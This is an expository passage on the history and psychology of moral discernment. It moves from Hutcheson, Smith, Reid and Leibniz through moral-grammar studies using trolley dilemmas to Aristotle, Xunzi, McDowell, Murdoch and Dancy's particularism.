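Gilbert Burnet raised a different problem in the *London Journal*, where he and Hutcheson exchanged public letters between April and December 1725. Burnet accepted that people have a moral sense and thought that it usually agrees with reason, because a wise Creator designed both. But he wanted "some further test" of whether his moral sense was right, and until he had one he could not enjoy its pleasures without suspicion. He believed that morality is as certain as mathematics. He argued that tracing a moral claim back to only a feeling proves nothing, whereas reason can trace it back to something self-evident.

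Hutcheson replied at length in his *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728). He granted that the moral sense can mislead us and that reason helps to correct it. But reason also corrects our sight, and nobody concludes that we get our ideas of colour from reason. He then asked what Burnet's standard for a good act could be. Conformity to truth would not separate good acts from bad ones, he argued, because "robbery disturbs society" is just as true as "protecting property makes society happier", and a robber can know both truths as well as a judge can.

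According to Boeker, Hutcheson next asked why we approve of pursuing the public good. Someone might answer that it is best for everyone to be happy. If "best" means morally best, the answer is circular. If it means that the most happiness results, we can ask why we approve of other people's happiness, and then we can only appeal to a moral sense or kind feelings. Hutcheson made a similar case against Samuel Clarke, who based morality on the natural "fitness" of some actions. Compassion is fit for making people happy and theft is fit for making them miserable, so we can't tell from fitness alone which to prefer.

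Sheridan (2007) argues in *The Metaphysical Morality of Francis Hutcheson* that Hutcheson meant this to correct Clarke rather than reject him, since both men believed in an order that God had designed. Boeker finds the comparison too broad, because Clarke thought relations of fitness exist in things themselves, whereas Hutcheson thought relations exist only in minds that compare things.

I think Hutcheson is right about where reasons stop, but he doesn't give Burnet the test Burnet wanted. Reasoning can show someone that an act he admires does more harm than he supposed, but it can't correct a man who knows all the facts and enjoys the harm. Hutcheson held that we cannot call the moral sense itself good or evil, just as we cannot call the sense of taste sweet or bitter. His former student Adam Smith disagreed. Smith wrote that if we saw a man cheering at a cruel and undeserved execution,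 we would readily call his moral faculties depraved.

Another critic, John Balguy, complained that virtue becomes arbitrary if it depends on instincts that God could have made differently. Hutcheson ultimately relied on God's benevolence, holding that God could have given people a sense that approves of cruelty but would not have done so. A reader who doesn't share this belief still has no reason to trust a moral sense just because it is inborn.

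### Smith on where rules come from

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith rejected the idea of a special moral sense. He explained approval by sympathy, meaning that we imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of his feelings if we find that we would share them. But he kept Hutcheson's view that approval comes before principles, and described how those principles form.

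Smith argued that we first condemn particular acts without relying on a general rule, and form the rule later, when we find from experience that we disapprove of all acts of a certain kind. He imagined the first man ever to witness a murder, in which the victim had trusted his killer and complained with his last breath of the betrayal. The witness would be horrified at once, without needing to remember a rule against killing the innocent, and any rule he later formed would come from that horror and others like it.

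Smith thought we need moral rules because we are bad at judging ourselves. A furious man may feel that his enemy's death would be small compensation for the wrong he has suffered. If he has already seen how horrible other people's revenge looks, and has made it a rule never to act that way, the rule can hold him back when his feelings don't. Once people have such rules, they quote them in arguments, and Smith believed this had misled earlier philosophers into supposing that everyone judges as a court does, by looking up the law first and then considering the case.

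This is a plausible account of how somebody could arrive at a moral rule without a teacher. It is less plausible for most children, who hear "don't hit" long before they have seen enough hitting to generalise from. It is also a weak argument for innateness, because people could generalise from trained reactions in the same way. A girl who had learned, as James Mill described, to dislike lying could notice that she disliked every lie and form a rule against it.

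Smith himself gave other people a large part in the process. When conduct shocks us, he wrote, we hear everyone around us condemn it too, which strengthens our feeling and assures us that it is proper. He also thought that a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that society provides. Smith's moral faculty is therefore closer to the songbird that needs to hear some song than to the one that can sing without hearing any.

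### Reid on judgement and growth

Thomas Reid, who succeeded Smith as professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, accepted the term "moral sense" as long as it didn't mean a mere capacity to feel. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he argued that sight involves judgement as well as sensation. Someone who sees a tree also judges that there is a tree. He thought moral approval likewise includes a judgement, usually accompanied by a feeling.

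Reid's argument for this comes from ordinary speech. If a friend tells me that a certain man behaved well, I can disagree without giving offence. If my friend says that the man's conduct gave him an agreeable feeling, I can't disagree without implying that he is lying about his feelings. The two remarks must therefore mean different things, but a theory that reduces approval to feeling makes them the same. Hutcheson might have escaped this objection if he meant that goodness is a quality in the action, but Reid's version is clearer.

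Treating moral approval as a judgement also changes the answer to Burnet, because a judgement can be true or false, and so it makes sense to ask whether the moral faculty is right. Reid replied that every faculty is in the same position, since we can't certify even our reasoning without reasoning. In an earlier book he had remarked that reason and perception "came both out of the same shop", so someone who trusts one without an outside test has no good reason to refuse to trust the other. Reid extended that trust to conscience.

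Reid counted some moral rules as self-evident, including the rule that we should treat others as we would think it right for them to treat us. Locke had denied that this rule is self-evident. Reid compared such rules to the axioms of geometry, which people must be mature and clear-headed to see but don't believe merely because someone told them. He did not claim that babies know them. He wrote that God has planted the seeds of moral discernment in us, but that they come up in their own season and the young plant bends easily. Its growth, he thought, depends heavily on education and exercise, and bad company and bad teaching can spoil it.

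### Whether so much cultivation leaves anything innate

On Reid's account, the moral sense looks rather like something people learn. He holds, as Locke does, that children need instruction, good examples and years of practice to tell right from wrong.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the century after Mencius, thought that people are bad by nature and become good only by effort, as crooked wood becomes straight only when a carpenter steams and presses it. He asked what use the sages and their rituals would be if people were already good. But Mencius also wanted people to study the sages and practise the rituals. The two men's schools might have been hard to tell apart, so we can't decide between their views by how much education people need.

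Mencius and Xunzi differed about what moral education contributes. Mencius said that barley seeds sown at the same time ripen alike, and that differences in the crop come from the soil, the rain or the farmer's work. He also told of a farmer who killed his sprouts by tugging at them to help them grow. Barley needs rain, but the rain doesn't make it barley instead of millet. If moral education is like rain, a child needs it but doesn't get the distinction between kind and cruel from it. If it is like the carpenter's press, as Xunzi held, the shape comes from outside, and another press would have produced another shape.

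That difference could in principle be tested. On Mencius's view, it should be harder to bring children up to admire cruelty than kindness, even with equal effort and rewards. J. S. Mill's account of moral feeling doesn't obviously predict this, since on that account people come to hate whatever their society blames. Hutcheson admitted that education can make people feel "an abhorrence without Reason" at harmless acts, but he thought it could not make them approve of cruelty unless they mistook it for a benefit. The experiment would be unethical, and history is a poor substitute because cruel societies nearly always tell their members that the victims deserve their treatment or that some greater good requires it.

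Even a clear result would leave part of the dispute open. Mill and Prinz both grant that people naturally care about others, and that alone might make kindness easier to teach. An empiricist can therefore accept everything the example of the child at the well shows. For Hutcheson and Reid to be right, there must also be an inborn tendency to approve of the person who helps and disapprove of the one who harms, even in someone who gains nothing either way and has not yet had the chance to learn it from other people.

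## The view that people are born with unconscious moral rules

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke chapter by chapter in *New Essays on Human Understanding*. He wrote it in 1704 as a dialogue between a follower of Locke and a character who speaks for Leibniz. (Jonathan Bennett's version in modern English dates from 2005.) Leibniz thought Locke had refuted only a crude theory in which moral truths are displayed in the mind like a magistrate's orders on a Roman notice-board.

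Locke assumed that nobody can have a principle in mind without knowing it. Leibniz replied that we know countless things we aren't thinking about, because memory keeps them until we need them. He asked why, if we can hold acquired knowledge without noticing it, we couldn't also be born with knowledge we don't notice.

Leibniz compared general truths to the unstated premises of an argument. Someone who says "she's a surgeon, so she must have been to university" relies on the premise that all surgeons have been to university, without saying it and probably without thinking it. Leibniz believed that people rely in the same way on the principle that a thing cannot both be and not be. Locke had objected that most of mankind has never heard of this principle. Leibniz answered that anyone gets upset when a liar contradicts himself about something that matters to them. He wrote that general principles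 are as necessary for thought "as muscles and tendons are for walking", even if we never think about them.

### Leibniz on marble and instinct

Locke also objected that if an innate truth is only one that people are able to learn, then every truth they ever learn is innate. Leibniz answered by comparing the mind to veined marble. A sculptor can carve any figure from a uniform block, but a block whose veins outline Hercules is better suited to that figure, even though uncovering it takes a lot of work. Leibniz thought the mind is similarly predisposed to certain truths, rather than equally ready to learn any.

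He therefore rejected the claim that whatever people learn is not innate. Children have to learn arithmetic, but he thought a person could in principle work it all out with their eyes closed. He argued that no number of examples could show that a sum must always come out the same, so our certainty about it has to come from the mind itself.

Leibniz called a truth innate if the mind can prove it from its own resources, however the person came to believe it, whereas this report uses "innate" to mean "not learned". He accepted that his definition makes all of arithmetic and geometry innate. He treated the golden rule in the same way, agreeing with Locke that it needs a proof, which doesn't stop a truth from being innate in his sense. He added that the rule also needs clarifying, since we would all like more than our share and it can't follow that we should give other people more than theirs.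 Whether a child could come to distinguish kindness from cruelty without being taught is a separate question. Leibniz's comparison of the mind to veined marble is more relevant to it, because veins make some figures easier to carve than others, much as Mencius thought children take more readily to kindness than to cruelty.

Leibniz thought that proving a moral truth takes more attention than most people can spare. He wrote that because morality matters more than arithmetic, God has also given us instincts that lead us at once, without reasoning, to "a part of what reason commands". Instinct leads us to act humanely because it pleases us, while reason leads us to do so because it is right. Similarly, we eat mostly because we enjoy it, though we also need to. Roinila's *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge* interprets Leibniz as saying that we can reach the same moral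 knowledge through either reason or instinct alone, and that we sometimes reach it through instinct first.

Locke accepted that people are born with a desire for happiness, but he called it an inclination, not a truth. Leibniz said that an innate inclination becomes a precept when the understanding expresses it, and that the precept is then innate as well. This argument establishes rather little, because by the same reasoning any inborn aversion contains an innate truth, and Locke could accept that while disliking the word "truth".

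Leibniz listed many moral instincts, including affection for our own species, parents' love for their children, loathing of incest and the wish to bury the dead. He admitted that it is hard to tell instincts from customs, though he thought people usually can. Locke had argued that innate principles should show most clearly in young children. Leibniz replied that people find innate truths only by paying attention, and that children attend mainly to their bodily needs. That might explain why children don't know truths of reason, but not why moral instincts would fail to show early, since by his own account instincts work without reasoning.

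### Grammar as a model

Leibniz had no method for finding out which unstated principles people rely on. Noam Chomsky's linguistics later seemed to offer one. English speakers form the plural of "cat" with an *s* sound and the plural of "dog" with a *z* sound. Most have never noticed this, yet they do it correctly even with invented words. A linguist collects many such facts, including speakers' judgments of new sentences, looks for rules that would produce them, and concludes that speakers know those rules tacitly.

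In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls suggested describing people's sense of justice in the same way. He warned that the right description might involve principles well beyond those people cite in everyday life. Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser turned this suggestion into a research programme. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* (2007), Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman proposed that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. They traced the idea to Adam Smith, although Smith thought that people form moral rules only after reacting to particular cases.

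Nativists can also use the comparison with language to answer Locke's evidence about foreign customs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* explains, Chomsky held that the basic structure of grammar is innate and that culture selects among the variants it allows. Children everywhere could similarly start with the same moral structure and grow up with different moralities. Hauser further concluded that a second morality should be as hard to acquire as a second language.

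### Turning a train and pushing a man

Most of the evidence for moral grammar comes from two imaginary cases. Philippa Foot described a runaway tram in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added a man on a footbridge. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested versions of both on about 5,000 visitors to a website. In one, Denise is a passenger on an out-of-control train that will kill five people on the track ahead. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, Frank is standing on a footbridge above the track and can save the five only by shoving a heavy man into the train's path. Both actions would kill one person and save five, but 89% of participants said that Denise may turn the train and only 11% said that Frank may shove the man.

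Mikhail (2007) argues in *Universal moral grammar* that ordinary people are intuitive lawyers who reach these verdicts by unconsciously applying two rules. One forbids intentional battery, the legal term for deliberate contact that harms another person's body. The other is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harming a person for a greater good if the harm is a side effect and not the means.

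The stories describe what somebody does and what happens as a result. They do not mention battery, means or intentions, so the listener has to infer these. According to Mikhail, people do this unconsciously and in stages.

The listener starts by putting the events in causal order. Denise turns the train off the main track, which saves the five, and the train then runs along the side track and kills the man there. Frank shoves the man onto the track, the train hits him, and his body stops it, which saves the five. The listener also sorts the effects into good and bad, counting a death as bad and preventing one as good.

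Next, the listener separates means from side effects by checking whether the bad effect helps cause the good one. Denise's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect. In Frank's case, the train would not stop without the collision, so the collision is a means.

The listener can then work out what Denise and Frank intend, even though the stories don't mention it. Mikhail supposes that we assume people mean well unless something suggests otherwise, so we take both of them to be trying to save the five. People who aim at a goal also intend the means they choose. Frank therefore intends the train to hit the man, while Denise only foresees that it will.

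Finally, the listener applies the rules. In a later paper, *Any Animal Whatever* (2013), Mikhail breaks harmful battery down into an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and the harmful contact that results. Frank's shove has all three. Denise's act lacks the intention, so the five lives she saves can justify the harm. Frank saves five people too, but on Mikhail's account the greater good can't justify inflicting this kind of harm on purpose.

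If Mikhail is right, people feel horror at what Frank does after this analysis. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had argued that emotion comes first and drives such verdicts. They scanned people's brains while they considered 25 "personal" dilemmas, including Frank's, and found more activity in regions associated with emotion. Mikhail classified 22 of these dilemmas as battery or homicide, two as sexual assault and one as a negligent failure to rescue. He argues that people have to recognise an act as an attack before it can upset them as one. That is reasonable, and the scans don't settle which comes first. But the fit between the dilemmas and the law is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made the law presumably had the same reactions as everyone else and may have drawn its categories to match.

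The cases of Denise and Frank also differ in too many ways to test the principle of double effect. For instance, Frank touches his victim, and he creates a new danger while Denise redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore added two cases that are much more alike. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train round a loop of track leading back towards the five. On Ned's loop, the train will hit a heavy man, whose weight will stop it. On Oscar's, it will hit a heavy object that will stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Of those who judged Ned's case, 56% said he may throw the switch, compared with 72% for Oscar's.

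The principle of double effect predicts a difference in this direction. But the gap is 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank, so most of the difference between the famous cases probably comes from something else. A majority also allowed Ned to use a man as a means of stopping the train, which Mikhail's rules forbid.

Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern in every group large enough to test, whatever people's age, sex, religion or education. This is limited evidence about human beings in general, since more than four in five of those who judged Denise or Frank were from the United States.

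### Whether people can state the rules they follow

If people judge by tacit rules, they should often be unable to explain their verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt became known for a story that seemed to show this. A brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say this is wrong. When they mention the risk of a deformed child or of emotional harm, the interviewer reminds them that the story rules it out. Many eventually admit they have run out of reasons but still insist the act was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

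Royzman, Kim and Leeman challenged this interpretation in 2015. They argued that many of Haidt's puzzled people still had a reason, because they didn't believe such an affair would be harmless, even though the interviewer said nobody was hurt.

Even if Haidt's account is right, it doesn't show that anybody is using a tacit rule. His interviewees could easily have stated a rule that fits their verdict, such as that brothers and sisters shouldn't have sex, but they couldn't defend it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) made this criticism in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* and designed an experiment that avoids the problem. They first established which distinctions people's verdicts depend on, then asked whether people could name them.

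The experimenters had 332 people use a website to rate acts and omissions in a set of scenarios on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, each designed to differ in one respect. Six pairs compared causing harm with allowing it, six compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and six compared harm by physical contact with harm at a distance. In 17 of the 18 pairs, people on average judged the first kind of harm significantly worse than the second. The experimenters then showed participants some pairs whose two scenarios they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named any difference between the two scenarios that could account for the ratings.

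| What the pair varied | Gave a sufficient reason | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or failing to act | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Means or side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Physical contact or none | 60% | 4% | 13% |

People could usually explain why they thought acting was worse than failing to act. They mostly could not explain why they thought harm used as a means was worse than harm caused as a side effect, although their ratings reflected the distinction. Many people identified physical contact as the difference between two cases but then rejected it as a reason for judging them differently. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

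The difference between means and side effects also had a small influence on the ratings, half a point or less in five of the six pairs, so people might have struggled to explain it because they hardly felt it. Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the differences and still found that people's explanations varied with the kind of pair. Their results are good evidence that people can follow a distinction they can't put into words, though about a third did put this one into words. The experimenters didn't claim to know what mechanism makes people sensitive to these distinctions, but they thought their results fitted badly with Mikhail's single system, because people seem to have conscious access to some principles and not others.

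Hauser and colleagues also asked people to explain their verdicts. Among those who permitted Denise's act and condemned Frank's, 70% of the explanations that counted were insufficient, even though naming any factual difference between the cases would have been enough. That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers had excluded 267 of the 597 explanations for being blank or adding something to the story, such as the claim that a man's body couldn't stop a train. People who had read some moral philosophy did better than those who hadn't, but only 41% of them gave a sufficient explanation.

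The results for Ned and Oscar fit moral grammar less well. When people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave them different verdicts. To find more people who did, the researchers had to write again, on average 20 weeks later, to those who had judged only one case. They ended up with 23 usable explanations, three of which were sufficient. They thought people had given both cases the same verdict because the stories are so alike. But an English speaker who hears the right and wrong plurals of "dog" one after the other notices the mistake more easily. Judging Ned and Oscar together seems to make the moral difference disappear, so either the rule is weak or people can easily overrule it.

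### Whether a rule that fits is a rule in the mind

One possible objection to the idea of unconscious moral rules is that a set of rules could match all of a person's verdicts without having produced any of them. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same objection to Chomsky's grammar in 1970, when he distinguished rules that merely fit what people do from rules that guide them. An example from Leibniz illustrates the problem, although he meant it to make unconscious principles more believable. He wrote that we walk in conformity with the laws of mechanics without thinking about them. Hardly anyone supposes that walkers have these laws stored in their minds, because everything obeys them.

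Mikhail's legal sources show that different definitions can fit the same verdicts. The *Restatement of Torts*, a standard summary of American law, first defined harmful battery by five elements: an act, an intention, harmful contact, the victim's lack of consent and the absence of any special legal permission. Its second edition, in 1965, kept only the first three and moved consent and permission into separate sections on defences. According to Mikhail, the law itself didn't change. The two versions therefore give the same verdicts, so verdicts alone can't show which version people have in their heads, if they have either. Mikhail also revised his own definition after realising that his first, simpler one left out harmfulness and the difference between acting and failing to act.

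*A Linguistic Analogy* reconstructs how Mikhail infers moral rules from people's judgements. Most people think a bystander may turn a trolley onto one person to save five, but a surgeon may not cut up one patient to give organs to five others. These judgements seem contradictory until we describe the cases in technical legal terms, because only the surgeon commits purposeful battery. Mikhail concludes that people must be analysing the acts by rules that use such concepts.

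The best reply to Quine's objection is that people judge new cases by features that the stories don't mention. They can't be remembering the answer, and they can't react to Frank's intention until they have worked out what it is. According to *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010), supporters of moral grammar argue that moral judgement requires computations over representations of agents and intentions. The comparison with walking fails here, because a walker can obey the laws of mechanics without representing forces.

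But this reply shows only that people represent causes and intentions. They could do that and still judge Frank without any moral rule, perhaps because his act resembles assaults they have seen adults condemn, or because they have learned to recoil from anyone who attacks people. To show that people use a rule, researchers need evidence beyond the verdicts. Mikhail suggests, for example, that other animals might respond to harmful battery in its simple three-part form but fail to understand defences such as consent. That would be some reason to think that the three-part rule is a separate part of moral psychology and not only a convenient way to organise the law.

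The representations may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether someone acts or fails to act also affects how much people think they caused an outcome, and that whether the outcome was a means or a side effect affects how intentional people think it was. These nonmoral judgements seem to explain much of the two distinctions' effect on moral judgements. If so, people may need only one simple moral rule, that it is wrong to cause harm on purpose, which a child could plausibly learn.

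Demont objects in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that Mikhail hasn't shown how the processes he describes produce an "ought". A historian can work out that an act was sacrilege under Roman law without disapproving of it. Similarly, a listener could classify Frank's shove as battery and not mind. Something still has to turn the classification into condemnation, and Hutcheson would have said that the moral sense does this.

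Even if people have tacit moral rules, those rules may not be innate. The rule for English plurals is tacit but learned, since other languages form plurals differently. Nearly all the evidence from the trolley cases comes from adults, who have had decades to learn. Cushman and Greene (2011) point out that some of the same patterns of judgement are already present in early childhood, which shortens the time available for learning. To show that the rules are innate, nativists still need a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that children encounter too little evidence to learn them. For the distinction between intended and unintended harm, that argument would have to account for how often small children hear somebody say "he didn't mean to".

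## The view that moral discernment comes from training, not rules

Mikhail explains how people judge new cases by supposing that they apply rules they cannot state. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, thought instead that a good upbringing and long practice enable people to see what to do in a particular case, and that general rules can only approximate what they see.

### Aristotle on practice

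In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts virtue with eyesight. We have sight before we use it, but we become just by acting justly, as people become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. He concludes that virtue does not come to us by nature. It isn't contrary to nature either, because training can't make something act against its nature. A stone will not learn to rise however often someone throws it upward. Nature makes people able to acquire virtues, and they develop them through habit.

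The idea that people become just by acting justly seems circular, because a child apparently has to be just already to act justly. Aristotle answers that someone can write a word correctly by luck, or because another person tells her how, before she knows any grammar. Similarly, a girl can share her toys because her father tells her to. She becomes generous later, when she shares knowingly, for its own sake and from a settled character. Practice also has to change what she enjoys, so if she still hates sharing, she isn't generous yet.

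Aristotle noticed that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. Moral practice can go wrong in the same way, so a child needs correction from someone who can already tell good conduct from bad. This is an example of what Heyes calls learning from other people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes Aristotle's remarks that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that "judgment depends on perception". Aristotle thought a good person gets angry with the right people, to the right degree and for the right length of time, but that nobody could give a formula for this. He compared a good ruling on an unusual case to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone. He also thought young people can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, which takes experience of many particular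 cases. But he said some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong, and scholars disagree about how far he rejected rules.

### Xunzi on ritual

Xunzi, who compared untrained people to crooked wood, also relied on practice. He thought such people want profit and comfort and envy anyone who has more, so they fight if they follow their inclinations. His remedy was *wei*, or deliberate effort.

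Xunzi accused Mencius, who believed that people are born with the beginnings of goodness, of failing to distinguish nature from effort. For Xunzi, a person's nature is whatever he neither learns nor works at, which is close to what "innate" means here. People have to learn courtesy, but not how to see. A hungry man who has learned courtesy lets his elders eat first, and a tired son goes on working so that his father can rest. Both act against their feelings, and Xunzi took this to show that courtesy does not come from nature. But his examples show only that hunger and tiredness are natural, because a person can have two natural inclinations that conflict, as an animal does when it is frightened but stays to protect its young.

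The training Xunzi recommended consisted largely of ritual, which covered everything from funerals to table manners. He wrote that some people, left to themselves, would forget a dead parent by evening, while others would never stop grieving. The mourning rites set a fixed period, which made careless people grieve longer and allowed inconsolable people to stop. Xunzi expected this kind of practice to reshape people's feelings as well as their behaviour.

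Xunzi fits this position less neatly than Aristotle does, because the ritual he teaches looks like a set of rules. But he didn't think students could become good from the rules alone. He wrote that the texts on ritual and music give models without explanations, so a student needs to be near a teacher whose conduct he can imitate. He wanted officials to judge cases not covered by any regulation by their likeness to cases that are. His students start from rules and eventually acquire a sense of which cases are alike.

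Xunzi also had to explain who invented ritual if nobody is naturally good. He answered that the ancient sages did, through long thought and effort, because they hated disorder. He compared them to a potter, whose pots come from his work and not from his nature. Hatred of disorder explains why the sages wanted peace, but not why anyone came to love ritual for its own sake. Elsewhere Xunzi wrote that every creature with awareness loves its own kind, which sounds more like Mencius.

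### McDowell on kindness without a code

McDowell (1979) defends Aristotle's view in *Virtue and Reason*. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation calls for, and calls it "a sort of perceptual capacity". Whether people literally perceive moral qualities is a further question. A kind person needs no theory of kindness, or even the word, as long as she thinks of comforting someone as "the thing to do". What she notices about the situation is her reason for acting, so her kindness differs from the blind instinct of a lioness defending her cubs.

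Kindness takes more than sympathy. Suppose Anna is crying because she wants another turn on the swing, but it is another child's turn. An adult who responds only to tears will give in. On McDowell's account, a fully kind adult sees that the other child's turn matters more, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. In one of his examples, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. A less considerate person might know the same facts and still go to the party. The kind person differs because her friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters.

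McDowell thinks we could not write down what a virtuous person knows as a set of rules. However carefully we drafted them, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even though nobody had changed their mind. He doesn't prove this, but expects any unprejudiced reader to find it plausible. He mostly argues against the prejudice, which is the belief that people can judge consistently only by following a rule that someone could write down.

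McDowell takes his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers fitted both the teacher's rule and whatever he was actually doing, and no finite run of correct answers could have ruled out the sudden change. We rightly expect that pupils won't do this, but McDowell thinks our confidence depends on people's shared reactions, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on such a sense, we can't dismiss a moral judgement as inconsistent merely because it depends on one too.

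This is a good argument against the prejudice, but it doesn't show that morality lacks a formula, since the number series has one. It also applies to every concept, so it shows nothing special about moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if Kant's moral law turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic, his followers "could sleep easily". Väyrynen similarly argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why no neutral description seems to capture what evaluative terms cover.

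McDowell believed that nobody can see the consistency in a virtuous person's conduct without grasping, from the inside, how she views situations. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, quotes a later paper in which McDowell adds that someone with only neutral descriptions of the cases might be unable to classify new ones. For example, a list of kind acts described without moral words might include giving a child food, refusing food to a patient before an operation, telling one friend the truth and keeping quiet with another. An outsider could study a very long list like this and still not know which other acts belong on it. This is a problem for inferring people's values from their behaviour.

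The same reasoning makes it hard to criticise a bad upbringing. The son of a slave owner also learns to see situations in a distinctive way, and he might say that outsiders fail to appreciate it. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* notes that McDowell does not distinguish being practically wise from having formed some particular ethical outlook. McDowell warned that selfish fantasy distorts our view of other people, and he recommended humility. But humility won't help the slave owner's son identify which of his perceptions to distrust, so Burnet's demand for a test of the moral sense applies here too.

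### Murdoch on looking again

McDowell's warning about fantasy comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, whose *The Idea of Perfection* (1964) describes a woman learning to see her daughter-in-law more fairly. The woman thinks that her son has married beneath him, and finds his wife good-hearted but unrefined, too familiar and "tirelessly juvenile". Because she is a very correct person, she always behaves beautifully to her daughter-in-law and hides her opinion. But she reflects that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch suggests imagining that the couple have emigrated, or that the young woman has died, so that the change can only be in the mother-in-law's mind.

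Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who located morality in choices and public acts. In her example, a mother-in-law comes to see her daughter-in-law as "youthful" instead of "juvenile". Murdoch thought that the mother-in-law makes moral progress without doing anything differently, by directing "a just and loving gaze" at one person rather than by applying a principle. The two words could describe the same behaviour, so she has to attend to this particular young woman to choose between them. Murdoch believed that moral training continues in this way well after childhood, as people go on learning value words, so that our idea of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty.

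The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example still relies partly on a rule. She knows that jealousy distorts judgement, a general principle she could state, and knowing it helps make her look again. Murdoch also admits that some people would say the woman is deluding herself, and that she might be reluctant to think of her son as unfortunate, but says the case she is picturing is one where the kinder interpretation is right. In real life, a fair mother-in-law and a self-deceived one could end up describing the daughter-in-law with the same adjectives, and neither could tell by attention alone which she was.

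### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count against another, or not count at all, depending on the circumstances. Philosophers call this holism about reasons. Dancy therefore disagrees with W. D. Ross, who built a moral theory in 1930 on the idea that some features always count the same way. Most people think this about breaking a promise: it always counts against an act, even if something else sometimes matters more.

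Peter Levine's *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives two examples. Returning something to its lender is usually good, but it is wrong if you learn that he stole it. Telling the truth is usually good too, but there would be something regrettable about willingly telling a Gestapo agent even the time of day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a joke, whose humour is normally a reason to tell it. If the joke would also be offensive, a holist can say that its humour is no longer a reason at all, whereas Ross would have to say that the offence outweighs the humour.

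Dancy's opponents reply that the exceptions may follow rules of their own. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" is still a principle, only a longer one. Kant, for example, apparently thought that happiness is a reason for an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy answers that if reasons vary as much as he thinks, any principles that fitted them all would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents say that whether they would be accidents depends on what rightness consists in, which holism doesn't settle. Holism therefore counts against short, simple rules but is compatible with longer ones.

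The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious view, on which there may be some moral principles, but they are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. Aristotle's position requires only this more cautious view.

### Whether anyone could learn a concept without a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a harder problem in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). A child hears adults call a limited number of acts right or wrong, yet she goes on to judge acts that nobody has discussed with her. The best explanation, they argued, is that she has picked up on something the earlier acts have in common. She could not do this unless right acts shared a pattern that we could describe without moral words, and in principle somebody could state that pattern as a rule.

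They allowed that the pattern might be complicated. Wittgenstein had pointed out that games seem to share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. Tsu explains that they replied that each game could still have at least one feature from a certain list, and that this too is a pattern.

They also gave an example of how new facts change our verdicts. We think an act is wrong because it broke a promise, change our minds on learning that the agent broke it to save a life, and change back on learning that many more people died as a result. They found it incredible that people could apply the word "right" so consistently if the acts it covers were only a jumble.

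Tsu discusses four replies. One, from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern simple enough for people to learn should also be simple enough to state, yet nobody has stated it convincingly even for games. This reply isn't strong, because children learn the grammar of their language even though linguists still disagree about how to state it.

Dancy draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare animals with typical birds rather than check for a feature that all birds share. A child could similarly learn what cruelty is from a few typical cases, such as hitting Anna, and judge other acts by how much they resemble those. This is a plausible account of learning, but if people weigh resemblances in the same way, all cruel acts still have something in common, which is that they are close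 enough to the typical cases.

John Horty's work on defaults offers another possibility. If you know that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that he flies, and you withdraw the conclusion when you learn that he is a penguin. A child could likewise learn that lying is wrong and pick up the exceptions as she met them, without ever having a complete list. But a default is itself a rule with exceptions, so on this account rules keep much of the role that McDowell wanted to deny them.

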